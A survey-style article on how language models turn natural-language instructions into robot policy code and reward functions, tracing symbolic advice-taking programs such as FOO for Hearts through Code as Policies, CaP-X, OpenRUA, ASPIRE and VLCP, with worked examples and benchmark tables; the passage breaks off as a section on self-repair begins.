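# Language models translating instructions into executable policies and reward code

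## What it takes to turn advice into behaviour

Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is computer code, so they can write programs. Engineers now use them to turn instructions in ordinary language into programs that control robots and game characters, or into scoring rules that the robots and characters learn from. Long before language models, in 1958, John McCarthy proposed a program that would take advice. From the late 1970s, researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit expressions and rules, tried to build one. They found it hard, partly for reasons that have little to do with how well a machine reads English.

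A machine needs a procedure to carry out what a person says they want. Advice is guidance from a person, in ordinary language, about what to achieve or how to act. For example, a person might tell a robot that clears dishes to "keep the glasses away from the edge of the table". The simplest case is a single instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Jones (1990), in *Brainstormer*, defined advice by its purpose, as information that someone communicates to help an agent make progress on a problem.

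Operationalizing advice means turning it into a procedure that the machine can carry out with the information and actions it has. For the glasses, the procedure might be to measure each glass's distance from the nearest edge and move any glass that is less than ten centimetres from it. Somebody has to choose the ten centimetres, because the advice didn't specify a distance.

The procedure must ultimately break down into things the machine can already do. A primitive is a ready-made function that a program can call, such as "find this object" or "move the gripper here". A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A very simple example is "if a glass is near the edge, move it, otherwise wait". A policy may be a program, or it may be a neural network whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line.

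In the second case people usually write a reward function instead of writing the policy directly. The function scores each step of behaviour, for instance by giving one point for every second that no glass stands near the edge. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the total score. The robot tries many movements, usually in simulation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

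### Advice about a card game

In Hearts, each player in turn plays one card, following the suit of the first card if they can. These cards form a trick, and whoever played the highest card of the first card's suit takes it. Each heart a player takes adds one point to their score, the queen of spades adds thirteen, and the lowest total wins.

A standard piece of advice is "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left", because that opponent is free to drop the queen of spades on the trick, and the player who led may well end up taking it. Players cannot follow this advice as stated, because they cannot see one another's hands. Mostow (1983) used this example in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*. Mostow calls advice non-operational when it refers to data or actions that the advice-taker does not have. Operationalization converts it into an executable procedure,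 which may be only a heuristic (a rule of thumb that usually works).

People make this conversion without noticing. If an opponent discards a club when someone leads diamonds, that opponent is out of diamonds. Players can also count cards. If eleven of the thirteen diamonds have been played and you hold one, only one is left among three opponents, so at least two of them have none. Both procedures follow the same advice, but they fail in different ways. Watching for discards gives no warning until an opponent has already discarded, which may happen on the same trick that the queen is played. Counting can give the warning earlier, but it requires tracking every card.

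How does a program get from the sentence to the procedure? Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Operationalizing Heuristics*, proposed to do it by program transformation. They wrote knowledge about the game in a language similar to LISP, a programming language in which everything is a nested list in parentheses, and defined operationalizing as rewriting a well-defined expression that no machine can execute into one that a machine can. Mostow's program FOO (First Operational Operationaliser) did this for Hearts. *Example Learning System*, a page of lecture notes from Cardiff University, follows FOO through the advice to avoid taking points:

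1. A person enters the advice as `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`.
2. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions, an operation called unfolding. In English the result comes to this: make sure that the player takes no points while everyone plays a card and the winner takes the trick. Nobody can act on that yet, since nobody knows how the trick will come out.
3. Case analysis splits the trick into its two events. Playing a card cannot give the player points, which leaves the moment when the winner picks up the cards, and FOO unfolds "take points" for that moment only.
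4. Partial matching compares two descriptions, the winner taking some card and the player taking a point card, and proposes a condition under which they are the same event: the player is the winner and the card carries points. The advice has become "do not win a trick that has points in it".
5. This still depends on who will win. After a few more steps FOO arrives at a rule for choosing a card: if the card follows the suit led and the trick may contain points, the card should be low.

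A player can follow that last rule by looking only at their own hand and the table, but it is weaker than the advice it came from. A low card still takes the trick if everyone else plays lower, and "low" needs a threshold. FOO produced a playable rule by giving up the guarantee that it would work, which Mostow's definition allows by including the word "heuristic".

The same sentence could also become a quite different program. Jones describes FOO as turning "avoid taking points" into a problem solver that uses heuristic search, looking ahead through possible plays and skipping the unpromising ones. This search would play Hearts differently from a one-line rule about low cards, though both are fair renderings of the advice. Mostow's later program BAR could operationalize the same advice in very different ways by applying different sequences of transformations.

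BAR was mostly an attempt to automate the choice of steps. It used means-ends analysis, in which a program compares the current state with the goal and looks for an operation that reduces the difference. It planned in an abstraction space, a version of the problem with much of the detail left out. Earlier means-ends programs typically relied on a handwritten table of which operation reduces which difference. BAR instead analysed the transformations themselves to find sequences that might help, so a programmer could add a new transformation without changing the rest of the system.

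### What people supplied by hand

Even so, a great deal of the work happened before the program started, or while it waited for its user.

- The translation from English into a formal expression. In 1979 Mostow and Hayes-Roth envisaged a system that would take in natural language and do this itself, with a person's help. In the Cardiff account of FOO, a human had to write the LISP clause.
- The definitions of the domain's concepts. Mostow and Hayes-Roth listed these as an input alongside the advice, and the derivation above shows why, since FOO cannot unfold "trick" unless somebody has defined a trick.
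- The transformation rules, such as unfolding, case analysis and partial matching.
- The choice among alternatives. Mostow reported that BAR's user still had to select among its plans, although BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of a thousand compared with an earlier operationalizer, presumably FOO. If a thousandfold cut still left a person choosing, the earlier program must have faced an enormous number of possible next steps.

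The translation into LISP deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because everything FOO did afterwards started from the translated clause. If the person who wrote the clause misread the advice, the transformations would preserve the error, and no step in the derivation compares the result with the original English.

These programs also left open how to combine the pieces of advice they had translated. *Automated Advice Taking*, from the same Cardiff notes, divides the process into requesting advice, interpreting it, operationalizing it, integrating it with what the system already has, and evaluating the outcome. FOO's output for Hearts was a set of separate pieces with no way to resolve conflicts between them. Years later, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues used eleven of these pieces in *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, and knew of no program that had actually played Hearts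 with them. Some pieces proposed cards to play, and might propose several at once, every legal card, or cards that another piece ruled out. Others described the state of the game, such as whether an opponent was probably out of a suit, judging from the player's own hand and the play so far. They did not specify how a player should use that description to pick a card.

Their answer was reinforcement learning, here applied to the weighing of advice. In the simpler of their two versions, the descriptive pieces sort every position into one of 512 types, and for each type the program keeps a weight for each of nine card-choosing heuristics, or 4,608 numbers in all. To choose a card, it adds up the weights of all the heuristics that propose it, and plays the card with the highest total. After each trick it updates the weights of the heuristics that had proposed the card it played:

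w ← w + α (w′ − w)

Here w is the heuristic's weight in the earlier position, w′ is its weight in the next one, and α is a small step size. At the end of the game, the final reward replaces w′. The reward is simply the points the player took in the game, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible result and 0 the worst. Over many games, the weights move towards each heuristic's expected reward in each type of position.

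In three tournaments of 100,000 games each, a neural-network version of the learner played against one opponent that chose legal cards at random and another that gave every piece of advice an equal vote. The learner did best, taking between 3.45 and 3.86 points a game, compared with 4.17 to 4.36 for the equal-vote player and 6.90 to 7.22 for the random player. Most of the improvement over random play therefore came from having operational advice at all, and a smaller part from learning how much each piece was worth. Since all three played at the same table, and one of them played at random, the figures are weak evidence of how the learner would fare against a competent person. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not try to build a strong player.

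They also noticed that different training set-ups levelled off at almost the same standard, and took this as evidence that the supplied advice limited how much improvement was possible. Weighing the advice differently can't produce a plan that none of the advisers ever proposes. For example, none of the advice covered shooting the moon, the risky plan of taking all the penalty cards on purpose.

### What people leave out

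Jones had a different complaint, that FOO treated advice as a specification and used it to build a complete problem solver from scratch. People usually give advice to someone already working on a problem, and they leave out whatever the listener can be expected to work out from context. Some other systems of the period accepted advice mid-problem, but they required it to arrive the instant a difficulty arose and to include detailed instructions for its use, so the adviser had to know the program's internals.

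His own program, Brainstormer, handled an extreme case in which the advice was a proverb. Its planner first worked on a problem by itself and stored a query every time it got stuck. In one example, the problem was a hostage-taking, and the goals included preventing similar crises. The planner lacked, among other things, an explanation for the crisis. A user then supplied the proverb "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful". Brainstormer matched this to the missing explanation, filled in that the hostage-takers had suffered from poor living conditions in refugee camps, and suggested building public housing for the refugees.

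Almost none of that plan is in the proverb. The program added the rest by assuming that its user meant to be helpful and had omitted the details for ordinary reasons. That assumption is sensible and probably unavoidable, but it doesn't establish whether this particular user had housing in mind. Brainstormer also required handwork, since it received the proverbs in an abstract planning vocabulary rather than as English sentences.

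### What a language model changes

A language model turns English instructions directly into a program, so nobody has to write the LISP clause, define a trick or pick the next transformation. An engineer describes the available primitives, adds the instruction, and gets back policy code, a program that acts as the policy, as in the 2022 robot system Code as Policies. Or the engineer asks for reward code, a reward function written as a program, and uses it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The same model that writes code for a robot arm can write a Hearts player that remembers who failed to follow suit. FOO got from "avoid" to "play low" through explicit steps that a person could inspect one at a time, but a language model's program comes with no such record. The model may add an explanation, but that is also generated text and need not match the code.

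Three problems carry over from the symbolic systems. First, an instruction can be ambiguous, and the program has to act on one of several reasonable readings. Second, the person leaves out, or has no way to pass on, facts that the program needs. Third, there is usually no formal statement of what the person meant, so nobody can prove that the program does it.

FOO and BAR also had only hand-written knowledge of the world. It is an open question how far what a language model learns from its training text makes up for this limitation.

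## Writing robot policies as code

Most systems in which a language model now writes a robot's program trace back to the method in *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The paper used Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained to complete code, to write short Python programs for robot arms and for a wheeled robot in a kitchen. The researchers did not train Codex further, but put any information about the robot that the model needed into the prompt, the text that a language model receives and continues.

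### From a comment to a running program

The prompt opens with a few import lines, which name the functions the program may call. For a robot arm at a table, these might be `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and sets it down on another. Next come several worked examples, each with an instruction written as a comment (a line starting with #, which Python ignores) and the code that carries it out underneath. The new instruction comes last, as a comment with no code below it. Codex's training data contained many comments followed by matching code, so the most likely continuation is a program for that instruction.

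From there the system works through these steps:

1. The model writes the program. Liang and colleagues always took the likeliest next piece of text, so that the same prompt would give the same program.
2. The instruction may contain a phrase that needs interpreting, such as "the left-most block". The program passes it to `parse_obj`, which is another call to the language model with its own prompt. The model writes a few lines that compare the blocks' positions, and those lines return a name. Splitting the work leaves room for more examples, because a prompt has a maximum length.
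3. The program may also call functions that don't exist yet. The system parses the code, lists every function that nobody has defined, and has the model write each one. It checks the new functions in the same way and goes on until nothing is missing. In one case the model wrote a function for the area of an object's bounding box (a rectangle drawn around the object), and relied on another function, `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, whose name was the only clue to what it returned.
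4. The system rejects any program that contains import statements, names beginning with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run arbitrary text as code.
5. Python runs the program, with the robot's functions available to it. The instruction and its code can then join the prompt, so that a later "undo the last action" has something to refer to.

The filter in step 4 protects the computer. Nothing in it concerns where the arm goes or what the arm might hit.

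Liang and colleagues found that letting a model call functions before defining them helped it solve more problems. On 37 small robotics-themed programming problems, the largest Codex model solved 81% when it wrote each answer in one piece and 95% when it could call functions first and define them afterwards. Newer models write helper functions without a special mechanism for it. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well current models program robots, found that the capable ones did so routinely.

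### A program for a moka pot

What does such a program look like, and where does its content come from? Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of models that write programs for the physical world, follow one instruction throughout: "put the moka pot on the stove". (A moka pot is a stovetop coffee maker with a handle on one side.)

Suppose the library has four functions. `find` returns the centre of a named object as three coordinates in metres. `move_to` moves the gripper to a point at a given speed, in metres per second, without tilting it. The other two open and close the gripper. A model could then write the program below, which is illustrative and not taken from any particular system. The comments on the right show where each line comes from.

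```python
# put the moka pot on the stove.
base   = find("base of the moka pot")       # library + instruction
burner = find("burner of the stove")        # library + instruction + guess (a burner)
handle = find("handle of the moka pot")     # library + guess (grasp point)
hold   = handle - base                      # guess (the pot won't tilt or slip)
above  = np.array([0, 0, 0.15])             # guess (height: 15 cm)

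open_gripper()                              # library
move_to(handle + above, speed=0.20)         # library + guess (speed)
move_to(handle, speed=0.05)                 # library + guess (speed)
close_gripper()                             # library
move_to(handle + above, speed=0.10)         # library + guess (speed)
move_to(burner + hold + above, speed=0.10)  # library + guess (speed)
move_to(burner + hold, speed=0.05)          # library + guess (speed)
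open_gripper()                              # library
```

The program takes two nouns and the word "on" from the instruction and every action from the library. The model had to fill in the rest, and some of its guesses are rather good. The gripper holds the handle, but the base has to end up on the burner, so the program measures the distance between the two and shifts its target by that much. Whether other guesses work depends on the kitchen. For example, fifteen centimetres of clearance is plenty on an empty stove but too little if a tall saucepan stands in the way.

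Some of these guesses may come from the engineer who wrote the prompt. If a worked example in the prompt moves a mug at 0.20 metres per second, the model will probably use the same speed for the pot, even though the engineer chose it for a mug.

The grasp point is the guess most likely to make the run fail. The survey by Li and colleagues opens with a scene, assembled from several real systems, in which the program aims at the middle of the pot's outline in the camera image and the gripper's fingers close on empty air beside the handle. The program above would not detect this failure because it never checks whether the gripper holds anything. It would move the empty gripper to the stove, open it and finish without an error.

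Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to write a program that stacks a red cube on a green one. The program looked up both cubes, added a fixed 5 centimetres to the height of the green one, moved the gripper there and opened it, without ever picking up the red cube. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that worked in simulation. The new program grasped the red cube first, then worked out the stacking height by adding half the height of each cube, which it measured with a library function. Success at stacking rose from 4% to 44% in simulation. A program can measure a height instead of guessing it only if the library has a function for this and the model uses it.

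### How "faster" becomes a number

FOO's rule for Hearts was "play low", but a person still had to specify how low. A language model fills in such numbers itself, with or without good grounds.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot moves right at a velocity of 0.1 until it sees an apple. The next instruction is to do it again, but faster, to the left and with a banana. The model repeats the loop, replacing "apple" with "banana" and changing the velocity to -0.2, which makes the robot move left and faster. Similarly, the prompt for a tabletop robot contains an example that moves a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3, and the model writes 0.1 when told to move a block "a bit to the right".

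Both numbers depend on an earlier number in the same prompt. Without the apple program, there would be nothing for "faster" to be compared with. The context fixes only the direction of the change, so a velocity of 0.12 would also have been faster. Doubling presumably reflects what was normal in the code that the model had learned from. Liang and colleagues offer the example as a sign of common sense about behaviour, but the simulated robot tasks they scored involved arranging blocks and bowls, so the scores don't show whether people would have been happy with the speed.

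The function that the program calls must also accept the number as an argument. `put_first_on_second` takes only two objects as arguments, so a program that uses it cannot make the arm go faster, however well the model understands the word. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that a prompt could expose only a handful of adjustable settings before it became overloaded.

Some newer interfaces make speed a standard part of every motion. In the one that Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, built for coding agents, a motion request contains a path p(s), where s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and a speed v(s) for each point along it. The timing follows from

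dt/ds = ‖p′(s)‖ / v(s)

which for a straight path at constant speed is just length divided by speed. A 30-centimetre movement takes 3 seconds at 0.1 metres per second and 1.5 seconds at 0.2. Because the speed can vary along the path, "faster" can apply to the stretch through open air and leave the approach to the pot slow. The system also checks the whole movement against the arm's limits before it starts, which should catch a number that is physically impossible. It won't catch one that is merely unwelcome.

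### Programs compared with plans in words

Before Code as Policies, language models usually directed robots by listing steps in English, such as "pick up the can," "move it right" and "put it down." Each step had to match a skill the robot already had. To move the can "a bit" to the right, the robot needed a skill built for moving things a bit to the right.

Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulator with one robot arm, ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. They also tested CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. They ran 50 trials of each task. Long tasks took several steps, such as putting all the blocks in matching bowls. "Seen" instructions and attributes (colours, positions and so on) could appear in the prompt or in CLIPort's training data, and "unseen" ones could not. The table gives the percentage of long-task trials that succeeded.

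| Instructions | Attributes | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 78.8 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Seen | Unseen | 36.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
| Unseen | Unseen | 0.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |

When everything was unseen, programs succeeded 80% of the time and plans in words 64%. Both easily beat the trained network, which suggests that most of the ability to handle new instructions came from the language model and a smaller part from writing code. Plans in words could not be used for tasks with exact geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because they cannot compute coordinates. Programs succeeded on 62% of those tasks when everything was unseen. On familiar geometric tasks, the trained network did better than programs, at 97.3% against 89.3%.

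Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the method struggled with instructions much longer or more abstract than its examples, and they expected "build a house with the blocks" to be difficult. The method also assumed that every instruction was feasible, and nobody could tell beforehand whether a program would be correct. Models have since become better at open-ended requests. Fu and colleagues told a robot arm to stack two cubes and a tennis ball as high as possible, without specifying the order. A vision model first described the scene, including the ball's round shape, and the program then put the ball on top. This demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but the 2022 system was expected to struggle with this kind of instruction.

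More recently, Ge and colleagues gave two current agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a fixed set of tools, such as picking something up and placing it, or pressing a button. The agents either wrote a complete program that used these tools and ran without further input from them, or called one tool at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. Across five simulated tasks, the agents succeeded 24% of the time when they wrote the program in advance and 56% of the time when they chose one call at a time.

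That is 12 successes against 28, out of 50 attempts each, and half of the difference comes from a single task in which the robot swaps blocks, so the result is less solid than it looks from the percentages. It is still consistent with the moka-pot program, which specifies fifteen centimetres and a handle before the arm moves. A program can include new observations during the run, but only at the points where its author added a check.

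### Asking for something other than motions

The moka-pot program specifies where the gripper goes. In several systems, the model writes something else and other software does part of the work. Li and colleagues survey the main ones.

ProgPrompt (Singh et al., 2022) prompts a language model to write a household plan as a program. The program includes assertions, which check that a condition holds before the plan continues. For example, a plan to move a pot to the stove might assert that the gripper is holding the pot before the robot goes there. In VirtualHome, a simulated home, the method completed 34% of its tasks with GPT-3 and 40% with Codex. GPT-3 did not fully complete any tasks when it planned in ordinary sentences.

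In VoxPoser (2023), the program produces a value map, which divides the space around the robot into small cells and gives each a number for how desirable it is to be there. Cells near the handle would get high numbers, and cells near a hot pan would get low ones. A motion planner, which is conventional pathfinding software, then looks for a route through the high-value cells. Advice such as "stay away from the pan" suits this format well because the model has to mark a region and decide how wide it should be, but doesn't have to plan a path around it.

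ReKep, from 2024, has the model write cost functions over keypoints, which are points on the objects whose positions the system knows in three dimensions. For the moka pot, two such functions might be

- the distance between the base of the pot and the centre of the burner, and
- the sideways distance between the knob on the lid and the centre of the base, which is zero when the pot stands upright.

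An optimizer searches for movements that minimize the functions the model writes, and it can adjust if something shifts on the way. The model now predicts which points matter instead of a route. If it omits the second function, a pot lying on its side on the burner could score perfectly.

A fourth system, PRoC3S, also from 2024, deals with the made-up numbers. The model writes a function but leaves values such as the grasp position and the height open. The system then samples values and tries each set in simulation, discarding those that lead to a collision, a bad grasp or a position the robot can't reach. If none works within a fixed budget, it reports to the model which constraints failed most often. Simulation can rule out fifteen centimetres when a saucepan is in the way, but it can't establish which burner the person meant.

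All four systems use software to calculate some of what the language model would otherwise have to guess. The coding agents of 2026 often take a simpler approach, writing ordinary motion programs and measuring whatever they need along the way. How well this works depends on the functions they can call.

### How much the primitives contribute

With `put_first_on_second` in the library, the whole moka-pot program shrinks to one line:

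```python
put_first_on_second("moka pot", "stove")
```

An engineer already chose the grasp point, the height and the speed and put them inside the function. If this line works, a good part of the credit belongs to the engineer, so a success rate for the language model is hard to interpret unless it accounts for those choices.

Burns, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *GenCHiP*, showed how much the functions that the code can call matter, even when the same kind of model writes it. Their tasks all involved contact, and included fitting pegs into tight holes, threading a cable through a channel and plugging in a waterproof connector. A function that only moves the gripper to a position does badly at these tasks. If the target is a millimetre too high, the peg never touches the surface, and if it is a few millimetres too low, the arm pushes as hard as it can to get there and may shut down or break.

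They therefore let the program set the arm's compliance, meaning how far it gives way when something pushes back. Each move takes a target position and a stiffness for each direction, and the controller makes the gripper behave like a weight on a damped spring:

F = K<sub>p</sub>(x<sub>target</sub> − x) + K<sub>d</sub>(ẋ<sub>target</sub> − ẋ) + Λ(ẍ<sub>target</sub> − ẍ)

F is the contact force, x the gripper's actual position, and the dots stand for velocity and acceleration. K<sub>p</sub> is the stiffness, K<sub>d</sub> the damping and Λ the inertia. Once everything is at rest, only the first term is left, so at low stiffness an error of a few millimetres doesn't matter much. Suppose the program sets the target position 5 millimetres below a tabletop. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with a force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. At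 10,000 newtons per metre, the force is 50 newtons.

A program could also set a condition for ending a move, such as the upward force passing a threshold. This allows it to search for a hole by lowering the peg until it touches, sliding it around until the upward force disappears, and then pushing. On a real arm with a force sensor, this set of functions, together with functions for estimating where objects are, improved the generated programs by a factor of more than three on one set of tasks and more than four on another, compared with functions that had no compliance. People still supplied some of the strategy, because the prompts could include phrases such as "perform a pattern search", which is a large part of knowing how to insert a peg.

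CaP-X takes functions away instead of adding them. Fu and colleagues had 12 models program seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each, at four levels of help:

- **S1:** high-level functions written by people, with exact object positions from the simulator.
- **S2:** the same functions, but the program has to locate objects through cameras.
- **S3:** low-level functions only, with examples of their use. The program has to find the object's pixels, turn them into a position in space and solve for the joint angles of the arm.
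- **S4:** the same low-level functions, with descriptions but no examples.

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The step from S2 to S3 is the most informative because the cameras stay the same while the high-level functions disappear. S3 also adds usage examples, which should have helped the models, but success still fell. Fu and colleagues found that crashes in the low-level programs account for only part of the drop. Many programs ran without an error but failed at the task.

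They also wrote programs themselves. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, used the same functions, and their programs averaged 88.5%. No model matched that figure when writing its program in a single pass. The comparison is a bit harsh on the models, since the people could run their code and debug it until they were satisfied, so it sets finished programs against first drafts. (When the models could see what happened and try again, they did much better.)

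Fu and colleagues point out that high-level functions also limit a program, because it can only do what its functions allow. When given low-level functions, some models wrote fallback methods for finding an object if the first method failed, which was not possible with the fixed high-level functions.

### A terminal in place of a library

Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, asked whether a model needs a purpose-built library. They ran Claude Code, a coding agent made for ordinary software work, with the model Claude Opus 5 and gave it a terminal on the robot's computer. The terminal gave the agent access to ROS 2, the standard software through which research robots publish sensor readings and accept motion commands. A short opening prompt stated the task and told the agent to find out what the robot could do, finish the job and check the result.

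The agent succeeded in 99.0% of its trials on CaP-Bench, the seven tasks from CaP-X. In 97% of those episodes it wrote its own code to measure the scene. One task is to fit a nut over a peg, and in one run the agent started from an overhead depth image, in which every pixel holds a distance from the camera. The camera hung 2 metres up, so subtracting the depth from 2 gave the height of each point. Anything between 0.825 and 1.3 metres was a nut or a peg. For the sideways position it used

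distance from the camera's axis = pixels from the image centre × depth / focal length

With a focal length of 579 pixels, an object 100 pixels from the image centre at a depth of 1.16 metres is 20 centimetres off the camera's axis. The agent estimated that the nut's handle was 30.4 millimetres wide. After closing the gripper, it measured a gap of 30.35 millimetres between the fingers, good evidence that it was holding the handle. It then lowered the nut in seven short movements and read the force sensor after each one. The moka-pot program above has neither kind of check.

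Chu and colleagues call this a "zero-abstraction" design, which slightly overstates it. The agent received a description of the robot, documentation with advice on taking measurements, and a small set of starter scripts. The robot also kept its conventional controllers and a service that calculates joint angles. On CaP-Bench, the agent seems to have used most of the scripts as reference material. It ran the script for moving the gripper to a position in 3% of episodes and read it without running it in another 41%.

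The next table compares success rates on the seven tasks, in per cent. The human programs come from CaP-X. CaP-Agent0, an agent built by Fu and colleagues, uses their low-level functions, repeated attempts, several models and a few stored helper functions. The remaining column comes from *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent developed the programs beforehand. The programs then ran without a model and succeeded in 490 of 700 trials.

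| Task | Human programs | CaP-Agent0 | RHO | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Stack cubes | 73 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fit a nut over a peg | 80 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Re-stack cubes | 47 | 89 | 54 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 94 | 74 | 53 | 99 |
| Hand over between arms | 91 | 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Average | 82.6 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 99.0 |

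The human average here is lower than 88.5% because it includes re-stacking, which Fu and colleagues left out of their single-pass tests. Without re-stacking, the human programs average 88.5% and OpenRUA averages 98.8%.

The two studies don't show that the purpose-built functions were holding the models back, because much else differed between them. The strongest models in CaP-X were from late 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas OpenRUA used the newer Opus 5. The choice of model clearly matters, since replacing Opus 5 with the weaker Sonnet 5 in the same workspace cut success on a different benchmark from 72.5% to 24.0%. CaP-X's single-pass tests allowed one program per trial, while the OpenRUA agent had up to 500 turns and four hours. Simulated time also stopped while the agent was thinking, so it was not penalized for thinking slowly. The starting positions of the objects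 differed as well. Chu and colleagues took the other systems' results from the original papers without rerunning the systems, and state that the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the interface.

The nut task shows how hard the causes are to separate. Chu and colleagues attribute the zeros partly to the force sensor, which their agent could read but which programs in the simulated version of CaP-X have no function to access. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Burns and colleagues found about contact. But the human programmers didn't have the force sensor either, and their programs fitted the nut 80% of the time. The missing function made the task harder but not impossible, so the earlier agents must also have lacked something else that the people had.

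Chu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, and the agent that reached 99.0% did much worse on a benchmark of kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 61% of the simple tasks and in 26% to 28% of those that combine several steps.

Separating the effect of the functions from that of the model requires running the same models with and without the functions. Embodied Skill Bench comes fairly close to this. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, it assembled 250 ready-made skills and tested them on 100 simulated tasks. Skills selected for each task raised a weaker model's score from 11% to 63%. In a separate run, restricting the strongest model to the skills lowered its score from 92% to 61%. These results suggest that ready-made functions make up for ability a weaker model lacks, while a stronger model does better if it can also write its own.

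## Repairing programs and storing them as skills

A language model's first draft of a robot program often fails, so many current systems let the model run the program, find out what went wrong and try again. Li and colleagues show one round of this in their moka-pot example. After the gripper misses the handle, the agent looks at camera images from just before and just after the grasp, and moves the grasp target from the middle of the pot's outline to the handle. Because a single success could be luck, it then reruns the program from fifty starting positions. The gripper lifts the pot in most of these runs. Finally, the agent writes a short note on the failure and the fix, and adds it to a library that agents working on other tasks can read.

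Repairing a robot program involves running it, recording what happens, diagnosing the failure, editing the code, rerunning it and keeping the version that works. Programmers do the same with ordinary software, but that software often comes with quick, repeatable tests. Each test of a robot program requires another run, in simulation or on a real robot, and a way to judge whether the run succeeded. In simulation, this is typically a check on the state of the objects, such as whether a pot is above a certain height.

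### A record of every call

If the agent knows only that the pot isn't on the stove, the fault could lie in the camera reading, the grasp, the planned route or something later. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, built a system of the same name that records every call a program makes to a primitive. For each call, the trace contains:

- the name of the function, its inputs and its outputs,
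- its return status, which shows whether it reported an error,
- the camera frames from immediately before and after the call, and
- where they exist, images with the detected objects marked, the candidate grasps, the objects' positions and the motion planner's results.

The agent chooses which of these records to open. In one example, a robot in a simulated home had to pick up a radio from a table. The images showed that the robot found the radio but repeatedly failed to approach it. The trace showed that the perception calls had succeeded, but every call to `navigate_to_pose` had returned a planning error. The agent worked out from the returned values and the logs that the targets were within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the planner rejects targets to avoid a collision. So it left the camera and grasping code alone and wrote a routine that tries approaching the radio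 from other angles.

Lu and colleagues measured the value of all this on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that takes familiar tabletop tasks and either moves the objects or changes the instruction. They used 30 tasks with both kinds of change, and ran each finished program in 50 layouts that the agent had not practised on. With the model Claude Opus 4.6, average success was

- 14% when the model wrote each program once, with 15 example programs to learn from but no chance to run anything,
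- 62% when it had the execution engine, which produces the traces, and a skill library, which stores earlier repairs, and
- 72% when it also had evolutionary search.

In each round of the search, the agent reads the three best programs so far and the traces of their failures, then writes several new programs. This helps when an agent keeps patching a plan that can't work. The search ends when a program does well enough on the practice layouts or the rounds run out. For each task, ASPIRE then runs the debugged program and the search's best program on further layouts to choose between them.

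Lu and colleagues credit the execution engine with the rise from 14% to 62%. But the version that scored 62% also had the library and could retry after a failure, which the 14% version could not do. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of the traces, the library and the extra attempts.

Debugging also lowered the success rate on some tasks. In 50 layouts with the objects moved, the program for putting a wine bottle on a cabinet succeeded 100% of the time before debugging and 24% afterward. Evolutionary search restored the rate to 100%.

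The agent also developed each program through practice, for one task under one kind of change. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) counts up to 75 practice runs per program before any evolutionary search. In a later rerun by Lu and colleagues, model use for debugging cost about $23 per task, and the search cost another $89 for each of the 31 tasks that went through it. Fu and colleagues' agent, CaP-Agent0, scored 18% on the same tasks without practising beforehand, although it could retry during the test. ASPIRE's own score has since risen to 99% with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a set of 80 tasks that includes longer ones.

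### Rewriting the program during the run

On LIBERO-PRO, ASPIRE restarts the task after a failure. A real kitchen has no automatic reset, so a robot may have to recover from wherever the failure left it. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the program during the task. Every 50 steps of a 500-step simulated episode, the model received two camera views, the robot's joint positions, the objects' exact positions from the simulator and the code it had last written. It then wrote a new control function for the next 50 steps.

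This method succeeded on 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%), with one attempt at each. The same system succeeded on only 2 (3.5%) when the model wrote one function at the start and couldn't revise it. The overall difference is too large to attribute to chance. For picking up objects, however, the two versions succeeded 6 and 1 times out of 10, and the confidence intervals for those counts overlap. Naouali and colleagues incorrectly state that the intervals don't overlap in any of their three groups of tasks.

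Repairing mistakes probably accounts for only part of the gain. Of 75 pick-and-place episodes, 55 contained a failed grasp, and a later rewrite of the code lifted the object in 15 of those (27.3%). A model that rewrites its code every 50 steps can also handle reaching, grasping and lifting one at a time. The single function had to cover the whole task in advance, although each worked example in the prompt covered only one phase. The tenfold gap may therefore overstate the value of noticing errors, but it is consistent with what Ge and colleagues found when their agents chose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one.

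Rewrites took a median of 18.8 seconds, which is acceptable in a simulator that pauses during the rewrite but would be a problem for a robot that is losing its grip on a pot.

### Feedback about the wrong failure

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested whether a model that fixes a program after reading about its failure has understood what went wrong, by giving the model feedback about a different failure.

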